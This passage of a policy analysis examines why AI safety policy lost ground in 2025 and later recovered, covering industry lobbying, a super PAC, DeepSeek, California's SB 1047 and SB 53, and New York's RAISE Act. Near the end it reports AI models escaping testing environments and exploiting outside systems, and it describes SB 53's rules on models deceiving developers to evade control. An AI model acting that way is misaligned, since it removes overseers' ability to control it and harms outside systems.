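Causes with no link to EA suffered just as much, which is what we would expect if the change of president were the whole explanation. The AI ethics camp lost ground in federal guidance. Kraus describes the administration also attacking European privacy and online safety laws, and Trump calling European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation". CSET reported that the National Science Foundation fired 168 workers in one day in February 2025.

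But some of the retreat began before Trump returned to office. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although 18 months earlier France had proposed covering such models. Kraus links the reversal to Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023. One of its co-founders, a former French digital minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. Some members of the US Congress were also becoming less worried about advanced AI while Biden was still president.

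### Company lobbying

Bordelon's 2023 articles had described effective altruists as dominating Washington's AI debate, but in 2024 he reported in Politico that company lobbyists were gaining the advantage. IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign, joined by the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that advanced AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would let China overtake America.

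Ted Lieu had called himself "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023, but later told Bordelon that he would need to know "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" before legislating. Jay Obernolte, who had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, called licensing "the wrong path." He said that his colleagues had become more realistic about AI and that its possible harms "do not include an army of evil robots" taking over the world.

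These interviews took place within months of the OpenAI crisis, so the timing fits reputational damage. But both men objected to the prediction of catastrophe, not to the people making it, and Bordelon credited the lobbying campaign with changing lawmakers' minds. Lawmakers and lobbyists interviewed for ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* also credited the lobbying, pointing to the lack of progress on AI bills, though this is weaker evidence because most bills fail anyway.

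The industry's presence in Washington grew. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted the federal lobbyists who disclosed working on AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted the organisations lobbying on AI. Its figures for successive years appear in ABC News, in Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) and in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

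| Year | Lobbyists working on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists | Organisations lobbying on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | Just under 160 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | About 460 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 648 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 774 |

Spending on AI lobbying also grew. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 and nearly $300 million from 2023 through 2025, which leaves roughly $170 million for 2023 and 2024 together. These totals exclude companies' in-house lobbyists but include some money for other subjects, because a firm that lobbies for a client on both AI and taxes, for example, doesn't have to report the two separately.

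Much of this lobbying had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, partly to protect musicians' copyright from AI companies. Lockheed Martin listed AI beside hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter in its lobbying on the defence budget. The totals therefore greatly overstate the campaign against safety rules, but companies still had far more lobbyists and money than AI governance groups. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the AI lobbyists hired in 2025, according to Tanglis and O'Grady. Groups concerned with AI governance typically spent a few hundred thousand dollars a year or less, Truthout reports, while Microsoft spent $10.1 million on lobbying of all kinds.

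About four-fifths of the increase in lobbyists between 2022 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2024. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* cites a Financial Times count in which about as many organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025 as in the first half of 2024. The companies had therefore built up their influence before Trump took office, and he was much friendlier to them than Biden had been.

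If company pressure caused the losses, AI safety should have lost rules that imposed costs on companies and kept measures that companies could tolerate. That fits most of 2025, when the reporting requirement disappeared but voluntary testing survived. But companies did not always get the policies they wanted. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both backed the moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted it down anyway.

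### Leading the Future

Eight weeks after that vote, some of the same people launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but not coordinate with candidates). It announced more than $100 million to support politicians friendly to the industry and oppose others. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024.

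Four people gave almost all the money that the super PAC Leading the Future raised in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, or $50 million of the $50.3 million in its federal filing, according to NOTUS (2026). Leading the Future said its whole network, including affiliated super PACs and nonprofits, had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The nonprofits don't have to name their donors. By April 2026 the network's total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Brockman later told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

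This money came too late to explain most of the losses of 2025. By August Trump had repealed the order, the Paris summit was over and the American testing institute had a new mandate. Politicians could have anticipated the spending, because TIME reports that Horowitz said in December 2023 that his firm would oppose candidates who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". Fairshake's record in 2024 made such a threat credible. But it is hard to find a decision from early 2025 that clearly depended on the threat.

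Donations to Trump himself came earlier. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says the industry began spending heavily on the incoming administration in late 2024. But Trump had promised to repeal the order a year before that, so these donations probably helped the companies more with later decisions than with the repeal.

The OpenAI crisis could have contributed to Leading the Future in a way that has little to do with officials' opinion of EA. When the board fired Altman, it also removed Brockman as chairman, which gave him a personal reason to distrust people who wanted to restrain AI companies. But he also had a very large financial incentive to oppose regulation, and Andreessen and Horowitz had been fighting it even though neither had lost a board seat in the crisis.

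### China and economic growth

Governments see more disadvantages in safety rules when they think a rival is about to overtake them. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump repealed Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones. R1 can't explain the repeal, but it was a strong argument against replacing the order.

A week after DeepSeek's release, American shares lost more than $1 trillion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said DeepSeek had proved Trump right to cancel Biden's rules, because they had held back American companies while China imposed nothing similar. But China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations (Meyer 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). DeepSeek's reported training cost of less than $6 million also made American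 companies look more vulnerable than they were. That figure covered only the final training run, and CSET put the company's total spending closer to $1 billion.

Both parties shared the alarm. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment" that showed why Congress should invest in AI, according to The Diplomat (2025). Third Way, a centre-left think tank, warned that bipartisan support for guardrails might weaken. In April Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, told Obernolte's House subcommittee that "fear-based policies" would let China win. He recommended preempting or pausing the almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals then pending. The House passed the moratorium on state AI laws the following month.

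A government worried only about China would have kept the best AI chips away from Chinese companies, a policy that many safety advocates also supported. After DeepSeek's release, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the Commerce Department to tighten those controls. Yet the administration later approved sales of advanced chips to China, as Bloomberg Government notes. Fear of China was probably sincere in much of Congress, but the White House seems to have given it more weight when it supported what American companies wanted.

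Hopes for economic growth also worked against AI regulation, including where Trump had no authority. At the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment and promised simpler rules. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had signed a major state AI law in 2024, but by the summer of 2025 he supported a federal moratorium on such laws. By then OpenAI said its revenue exceeded $10 billion a year, so politicians could see what they might lose by slowing the industry down. In Washington, the White House's wish for companies like OpenAI to succeed "largely drowned out" the question of how to regulate them, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026).

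If economic competition caused the retreat from AI safety, governments should have retreated even where nobody associated AI safety with EA. France seems to fit this prediction, since its policy changed after the rise of a promising French AI company.

### Leicht's explanation

Anton Leicht gave a fuller account in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* in February 2025, just after the Paris summit. Leicht writes about AI politics and wanted the cause to recover. He thought advocates had succeeded in 2023 under conditions that no longer existed.

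In 2023 politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and urgently wanted briefings. Advocates could give them good information together with safety recommendations, as they had done with Rishi Sunak. By 2025 officials knew more, and many overestimated what they knew. They had less use for experts to explain the basics, so advocates had to compete for influence like any other lobby.

Advocates also no longer looked neutral. They could once talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about restraining big technology companies, because neither had heard the arguments before. Now Republicans recognised AI safety as something the Biden administration had wanted, and an aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

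Leicht then asked what incentives could lead a politician to prioritize AI safety, and found them missing. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules, but hardly any ranked them among their top issues. Opponents could connect their position to issues voters cared about more, such as the economy.

AI safety also had no party behind it. It was close enough to the Democrats for Republicans to retaliate against it, but Democrats did not campaign on it and barely protested when Vance rejected it in Paris. Its supporters therefore had to rely on quiet bipartisan deals, which work best for proposals that have few drawbacks and that neither party gains from attacking. AI safety's proposals had serious potential drawbacks, because they might slow growth, help China or offend politicians who had promised deregulation.

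Leicht did not expect events to solve this problem. Support for nuclear power fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but AI might appear safe until the first catastrophe. This mattered because Lieu had asked what harm he was supposed to prevent. Advocates had warned of extinction in 2023, and two years later they could point to more capable models but not to a disaster. The lack of a disaster would have weakened their case even if everyone had admired them. If this explanation is right, support should recover after a serious accident.

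Leicht's account overlaps with the claim about reputation. He traces the lack of public enthusiasm partly to EA's early decision to be an elite movement. He expects an advocate's past associations to count against them. He also doubts that renaming the cause "AI security" would help, because officials would soon recognise the same people making the same demands.

But the bad reputation he describes comes from Biden and SB 1047, and he mentions neither FTX nor the OpenAI board. A cause can get a partisan reputation by persuading one party's president to adopt its ideas. AI safety would probably have gotten this reputation even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

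Leicht's diagnosis has held up better than his advice. He warned advocates against backing broad state laws or forming coalitions with groups that opposed AI for other reasons, because they would share the blame for every unpopular result. Five months later, such a coalition defeated the moratorium, which showed that AI safety advocates could benefit from their partners' leverage even though they still had little of their own.

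### A ready label

People who blame the scandals could accept all these causes and still argue that EA's disgrace strengthened their effect by giving opponents a ready label. This argument is a version of the claim that the damage was delayed. It could also explain why AI safety gained ground in 2023, when the president wanted safety rules and had no use for the label.

Opponents did use labels. In November 2025 Sacks blamed opposition to AI on "propaganda money", which Fortune (2025) traced largely to the EA community. He also spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Reporters cited by Obsolete linked Leading the Future's nonprofit arm to a social media account called "Doomers are dumb".

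The dates count against this argument. Sacks had criticised "AI doomers" by August 2025, but his attack on EA's money came after all of the year's losses except Trump's December order against state AI laws, a result the White House's allies had been seeking since the spring.

Opponents also had plenty of attacks that didn't depend on EA being in disgrace. Leading the Future's directors warned of a "vast force" trying to slow AI down. They accused Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law, of "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The label "doomer" ridicules people for a prediction. If EA had kept its good reputation, opponents could still have called the same proposals alarmist, left-wing or Biden's, and Republican officials would probably have been just as receptive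 to those attacks.

Trump had already promised to repeal the order and needed nobody's agreement, so a label that made its supporters look worse could hardly have made repeal more likely. The label could have mattered more to an official with no firm view who was deciding which parts of Biden's policy to keep.

### How much is left for reputation?

The timing of the losses fits the other causes better than it fits reputational damage. The Seoul commitments came after both scandals, and the main losses began only on the day Trump took office, after two years of growing company lobbying. The cooling in Congress in early 2024 is more consistent with reputational damage, but it also coincided with the lobbying campaign.

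Comparing countries doesn't support the reputation claim much either. Britain had given people with well-publicised EA links important roles in its AI taskforce, and its testing institute still grew in 2025. France dropped the shared risk thresholds from the summit's agenda while it was trying to attract investment, and there is no sign that French officials were thinking about EA.

The audience test is inconclusive because nobody surveyed legislators before and after the scandals. Sacks clearly knew about EA's money and was hostile, but he was also a technology investor who opposed regulation. The House Science Committee, whose leaders had complained about secretive AI safety groups, later unanimously supported the American testing centre.

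The best evidence against reputation as a major cause is that the losses weren't specific to EA. The AI ethics camp had no part in either scandal and lost at least as much under Trump. His AI Action Plan also kept research on controlling AI and screening of synthetic DNA, both long-standing interests of EA funders. Officials trying mainly to punish EA would have done roughly the opposite. However, the ethics camp was further from Trump politically, so this comparison could hide a smaller reputational penalty for EA.

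| Loss in 2025 | Most likely causes | Room left for reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the reporting rule | Trump's promise of December 2023 | Almost none |
| No shared risk thresholds in Paris | Competition for investment, new US government | Very little |
| Narrower mandate for the US testing institute | New administration, industry pressure, no visible disaster | Some |
| Order against state AI laws | Industry and White House support for preemption | A little |

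The institute's mandate leaves the most room for reputational damage as a cause, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had a choice. Neither Trump's promise nor competition with China required Lutnick to leave out loss of human control. The institute also belonged to NIST, where staff had reportedly objected to Paul Christiano's EA links a year earlier. An official who thought of loss of control as an effective altruist's obsession might have dropped it for that reason. But Lutnick told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and in June 2025 it was easier to demonstrate that a model could help a hacker than that it could escape human control.

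## Did California reject one AI safety bill and pass another because of reputation?

Reputation probably doesn't explain the different outcomes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by AI, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill on the same subject. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both, and Democrats controlled the legislature throughout, which rules out a change of governor, author or ruling party as the explanation. SB 53 required much less of AI companies than SB 1047, and that difference can explain why Newsom signed it.

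SB 1047 is still worth studying because both scandals had an unusually good chance of hurting it. In California, outside groups can "sponsor" a bill by helping to write and promote it. One of SB 1047's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, and FTX had tried to recover $6.5 million from the Center. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also supported the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes him as a long-time effective altruist, and he is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman.

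### What SB 1047 would have done

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to check whether it could cause "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed on its own. The developer could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

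Legislators seemed comfortable discussing AI safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, discusses the possibility of human extinction and describes the bill's requirements as "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The committee also toughened the bill by requiring outside audits from 2028 and removing an exemption for developers who certified that their own models were harmless.

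The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action. The latter's director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a way to "hold Big Tech accountable", according to a California State Senate press release. The committee's list of supporters included the state branch of the Service Employees International Union, AI start-ups and many AI safety groups. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both eminent AI researchers, also supported the bill.

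The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. In August Wiener weakened it on the industry's advice. He dropped the threat of perjury charges and a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The Assembly passed the new version by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

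Opposition had grown a lot over the summer. By the end of August, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to a tally Pluribus News took from a Senate analysis. The opponents included AI companies, business groups, venture capital firms and San Francisco mayor London Breed. But the bill received only two fewer votes in favor in the Senate in August than in May. Most of the increase in votes against it came from the six additional senators who voted the second time.

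### How opponents used effective altruism

Opponents attacked the bill's EA links before the final votes. In July, Fortune (2024) quoted Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, responding "EA just doing EA things" to a list of EA-affiliated groups that supported the bill.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House, claimed in Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that almost everyone relevant outside the EA community opposed the bill. He also argued that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years, beginning with their shared work on housing. He said the Center for AI Safety, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, had drafted the bill "in all but name".

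An essay in From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, reprinted much of Ball's argument. It also listed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, among the billionaires who had backed the AI safety movement. This is one of the clearest cases of an opponent using a scandal against a particular AI safety bill, but Bankman-Fried was only one of three donors listed, and the essay's main complaint was that AI safety groups had money and reached legislators before other experts did.

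Neither writer claimed that legislators had turned against the bill because they distrusted effective altruists, though both had good reason to publicize any damage to EA's reputation that they had seen. Ball thought that AI safety groups had lost their early advantage in Washington because senators had heard from many other experts, and that this had not happened in Sacramento. The newsletter likewise said that lawmakers changed their minds as they learned more about the evidence.

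Ball's article is actually better evidence that AI safety groups still had access. He quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety, who said the Center set up its lobbying arm after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers", including Wiener. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, less than three months after the OpenAI crisis, and was evidently willing to have the Center as a sponsor.

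The attacks may still have affected people outside the legislature. A donor or adviser could have privately told Newsom that the bill was an EA project, and he could have been more inclined to listen because of FTX. But if the label was effective, it is odd that it had so little effect in the legislature, where the bill needed dozens of votes and every member could have read the attacks.

### What companies and Congress objected to

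Most opponents had other complaints. OpenAI wanted Congress, not the states, to regulate AI. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Wiener dismissed the idea that companies would leave California as a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company doing business there. The California Chamber of Commerce also wanted national rules, and told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amendment could fix the bill.

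Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators lengthy letters about the bill. The Markup (2024) found that the big technology companies had said little about its whistleblower protections, and that opponents had concentrated on its testing and safety requirements. One would expect this from companies worried about costs, whereas companies that mainly wanted to discredit the people behind the bill would have had less reason to go through it provision by provision.

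Some critics rejected the whole idea of catastrophic risk. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, told KQED that start-ups would have to pay lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* against hamstringing the state's leading industry over "a theoretical scenario". Effective altruists had done much to promote the idea of catastrophic risk, but these critics, like Ted Lieu in Washington, objected to the prediction rather than to the people making it.

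Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, whose seat Wiener hoped to win, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". She and the others agreed with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill. Pelosi probably wouldn't have called the bill "well-intentioned" if she thought it came from a disreputable movement, although politicians are often polite about bills from their own party.

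Wiener had met similar resistance to a law that had nothing to do with EA. In Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, he recalled his work on net neutrality, which prevents internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Telecoms and cable companies had insisted then too that this was a matter for the federal government. SB 1047 therefore met much the same opposition that Wiener could have expected for any bill that threatened a large industry.

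### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention effective altruism, FTX or OpenAI. He called the bill well-intentioned and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for how people would use a model, for example to make critical decisions or handle sensitive data.

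One part of the veto message could suggest that EA stigma influenced Newsom. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Many of these dealt with problems closer to the interests of the AI ethics camp, such as misinformation and deepfakes. But he might have made the same choice simply because he wanted more evidence, which he then asked a group of experts to provide.

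Others thought Newsom was protecting the industry. The first point in his veto message was that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written a year later, claims that he "buckled under industry pressure". It also quotes Jim Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who told the Sacramento Bee that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". Transformer and Steyer both supported regulation, so they may have been too quick to assume the worst, but the bill Newsom did sign makes their explanation more convincing.

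### The bill that passed

Li led the expert group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that AI companies disclose how they manage risks, report dangerous incidents and allow independent evaluation. It also recommended that the state consider stronger protection for whistleblowers. It compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Transformer noted the irony that a group including a leading opponent of SB 1047 had recommended much of what was in the bill. The main thing the report left out was a serious discussion of legal liability.

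Wiener based SB 53 on this report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the terms of both bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages after serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety | No new liability for harm |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
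| Audits | Compulsory outside audits | None |
| Transparency | Safety records public, with redactions | Large developers publish a safety framework and a risk report on each new model |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees could report violations to the attorney general or labour commissioner | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, but not for contractors |
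| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would also have let the state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to explain what they are doing about catastrophic risk and to do what they said.

Under SB 1047, a first offence could have brought a fine of $10 million even for the cheapest model covered, which would have cost $100 million to train. That is ten times the maximum under SB 53. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the fine could have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat.

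Lawmakers weakened even this lighter bill before it reached Newsom. An earlier version, which the Assembly committee approved by 10 votes to none, required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. Later amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which a company faced the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's analysis attributes these changes to "opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise describes lawmakers weakening the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

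The amendments made SB 53 cheaper to comply with but did not remove loss of control, the idea most closely associated with effective altruists. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If EA's ideas had embarrassed Newsom or the legislature, loss of control would have been the obvious thing to delete. Howard Lutnick had dropped it that June when he gave the American testing institute its new instructions.

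Newsom also signed SB 53 even though it has the feature he had criticised in SB 1047. It uses the same computing threshold, and its revenue test excludes even more companies from the full requirements. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed this out, citing DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The governor's experts had warned against thresholds based on developer size.

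This inconsistency suggests that the reason Newsom emphasised in 2024 was not decisive. The simplest explanation is that he was willing to sign a law that covered only the largest developers once it no longer threatened them with large fines and lawsuits. Alternatively, he may have thought that a false sense of security mattered less in a law that mainly collects information, and under SB 53, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

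The federal government had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. By September 2025, Trump had repealed Biden's reporting rule and the institute had a narrower mandate. Newsom therefore had a better reason to sign a state law than he had a year earlier, whatever he thought of its sponsors.

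### Which companies changed position

Anthropic was lukewarm about SB 1047 but enthusiastic about SB 53. Its letter supporting SB 53 praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also said the bill would formalise Anthropic's existing practices and stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. Anthropic had well-known EA ties in both years, so changing attitudes to EA are unlikely to explain its new position.

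OpenAI became less hostile, at least in public. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have weakened the law, but Lehane was not asking for another veto. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, so the company's leaders had not come to support regulation.

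Three trade groups that had opposed SB 1047 outright, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also softened their position. They thanked Wiener for the amendments he had already accepted to SB 53 and were prepared to drop their opposition if he made further changes. Meta and Google had opposed SB 1047, but neither is named on the committee's list of SB 53's opponents. They may have preferred to let the trade groups speak for them. Elon Musk's company xAI, which had supported SB 1047, isn't on the list of SB 53's supporters.

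### Three explanations

At least three explanations could account for SB 53's success. EA stigma may have defeated SB 1047 and then faded. The stigma may have remained, but SB 53 was weak enough to pass despite it. Or stigma may have had nothing to do with the veto of SB 1047. Each explanation implies different opponents of SB 53 and different arguments from them.

The stigma against EA does not appear to have faded in 2025. Opponents kept using EA as an insult, including in arguments about other AI policies. David Sacks was attacking "AI doomers" by August, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, and he attacked EA's money three months later. Less stigma would also have made it safer for Wiener to bring back liability and the shutdown requirement, but he left both out. He may have done so because he misjudged the mood, but nothing else about 2025 suggests that effective altruists had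 become more popular.

If SB 53 passed in spite of the stigma, opponents should have kept attacking its EA links, perhaps with less energy because they had less to lose. They could still easily have called it an EA bill. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was no longer a sponsor, but the committee's list of supporters still included Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience.

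If the veto did not depend on stigma, opposition to each bill should have depended on what it would cost the groups affected. Groups that stood to lose less from the second bill should have objected less, and the rest should have changed their complaints to fit the new text. This is largely what happened. Opponents of the vetoed bill had warned that liability would crush small companies and, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail for what others did with their models. Transformer reports that the complaints about SB 53 were about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

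The lists of opponents also fit this explanation. In June 2024, the Assembly committee listed 21 organisations against SB 1047, including two that would have accepted an amended bill. In September 2025, it listed nine against SB 53, all of which had been on the earlier list. Four of the nine wanted amendments. Supporters rose from about 40 to more than 50, and the new ones included the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and the University of California. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, but that would probably make the remaining opposition look larger than it was.

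Ball's change of opinion is particularly useful evidence because he had emphasized the EA link so heavily in 2024. He put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 at about 75%. Although he doubted that the bill addressed most people's worries about AI, he told Transformer "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". Wiener was still the author and AI safety groups were still among the sponsors, but the bill itself had changed much more than the people behind it.

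Choosing between the last two explanations is harder than this makes it seem. Formal letters to a committee are unlikely to contain insults, and Transformer's sources said that opponents of SB 53 made their case mostly in Wiener's office, so they could have brought up effective altruism in private. Stigma could also have slightly increased the opposition in 2024 without being necessary for the veto, and two bills are too few to measure an effect that small.

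The expert report let Newsom take ideas similar to those in SB 1047 from Li and two other respected figures rather than from a group with money from FTX and Open Philanthropy, and he may have needed that distance. But because Li had opposed the first bill, the report also helped protect him from criticism by technology companies, and he would have wanted that protection even if effective altruism had been unknown. Separating these two explanations would require a bill as demanding as SB 1047 from sponsors with no links to effective altruism, or a less demanding one from sponsors who were openly effective altruists.

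The fight over SB 1047 may also have hurt AI safety's reputation more than its existing reputation hurt the bill. By February 2025, Leicht considered it a liability for an advocate to have taken part in the fight. From the New World called it the first protracted media fight over AI legislation. Many people in technology may have first met the phrase "effective altruism" in an argument about SB 1047, so their hostility to EA in 2025 could have been a result of the bill rather than a cause of its defeat.

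### New York's RAISE Act

New York offers a partial check, because a different governor had to decide on a similar bill. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 53, the act required large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. But it gave them only 72 hours to report an incident and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

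Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act kept the 72-hour deadline and created a state office to oversee the largest developers.

Hochul, like Newsom, accepted a law about catastrophic AI risk but rejected large fines and a power to keep a model off the market. If EA stigma had been the main obstacle in New York, she would have had little reason to remove the expensive parts and still sign a law about catastrophic risk. The changes she obtained were almost exactly what companies worried about costs would have asked for.

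The two decisions were not independent, though. Hochul could use SB 53 as a model, and companies had a good argument for making the two states' rules match. Trump had also signed his order against state AI laws earlier that month. New York's decision therefore supports the explanation based on cost, but less strongly than an independent decision would.

### Tougher proposals in 2026

Newsom eventually proposed going further than the bill he had vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered a review of California's AI safety laws, and on 18 November he released the results. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for state safety standards and mandatory independent testing during a model's training, development and use. Under these recommendations, the state could order a company to shut down a dangerous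 model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their models, but it had no cap on self-improvement. The new recommendations also brought back outside checks, which legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier. Measures like these should have frightened Newsom most if he had been worried about looking like an ally of effective altruism.

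He proposed them when the attacks on EA were at their peak, two months after Trump's officials had begun denouncing the movement by name. Hostility from those officials may have made these ideas more attractive to a Democratic governor. If so, EA's bad reputation depended on the audience, and it did little to stop AI safety from gaining influence in the state where most of the leading companies are based.

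Newsom's office gave a different reason for the change, citing dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Nick Maduros, the state official whose agency wrote the report, said that "recent events" had shown the need for more oversight. In 2024 Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and by late 2026 he had much more of that evidence. If AI safety was weak partly because nothing had yet gone badly wrong, as Leicht argues, we would expect this kind of recovery. An explanation based on FTX gives no particular reason to expect one in 2026.

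Newsom also had less to lose because he was about to leave office, and a recommendation is much easier to make than a law. As with SB 53, he could point to respected experts rather than to the AI safety groups. The four outside experts who advised on the report included Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office under Biden, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

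The groups were delighted. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, urged Newsom and the legislature to act immediately, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work on legislation from January. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought it "very possible" that California would pass something like this early in 2027, and thought the states were more likely than Congress to act quickly.

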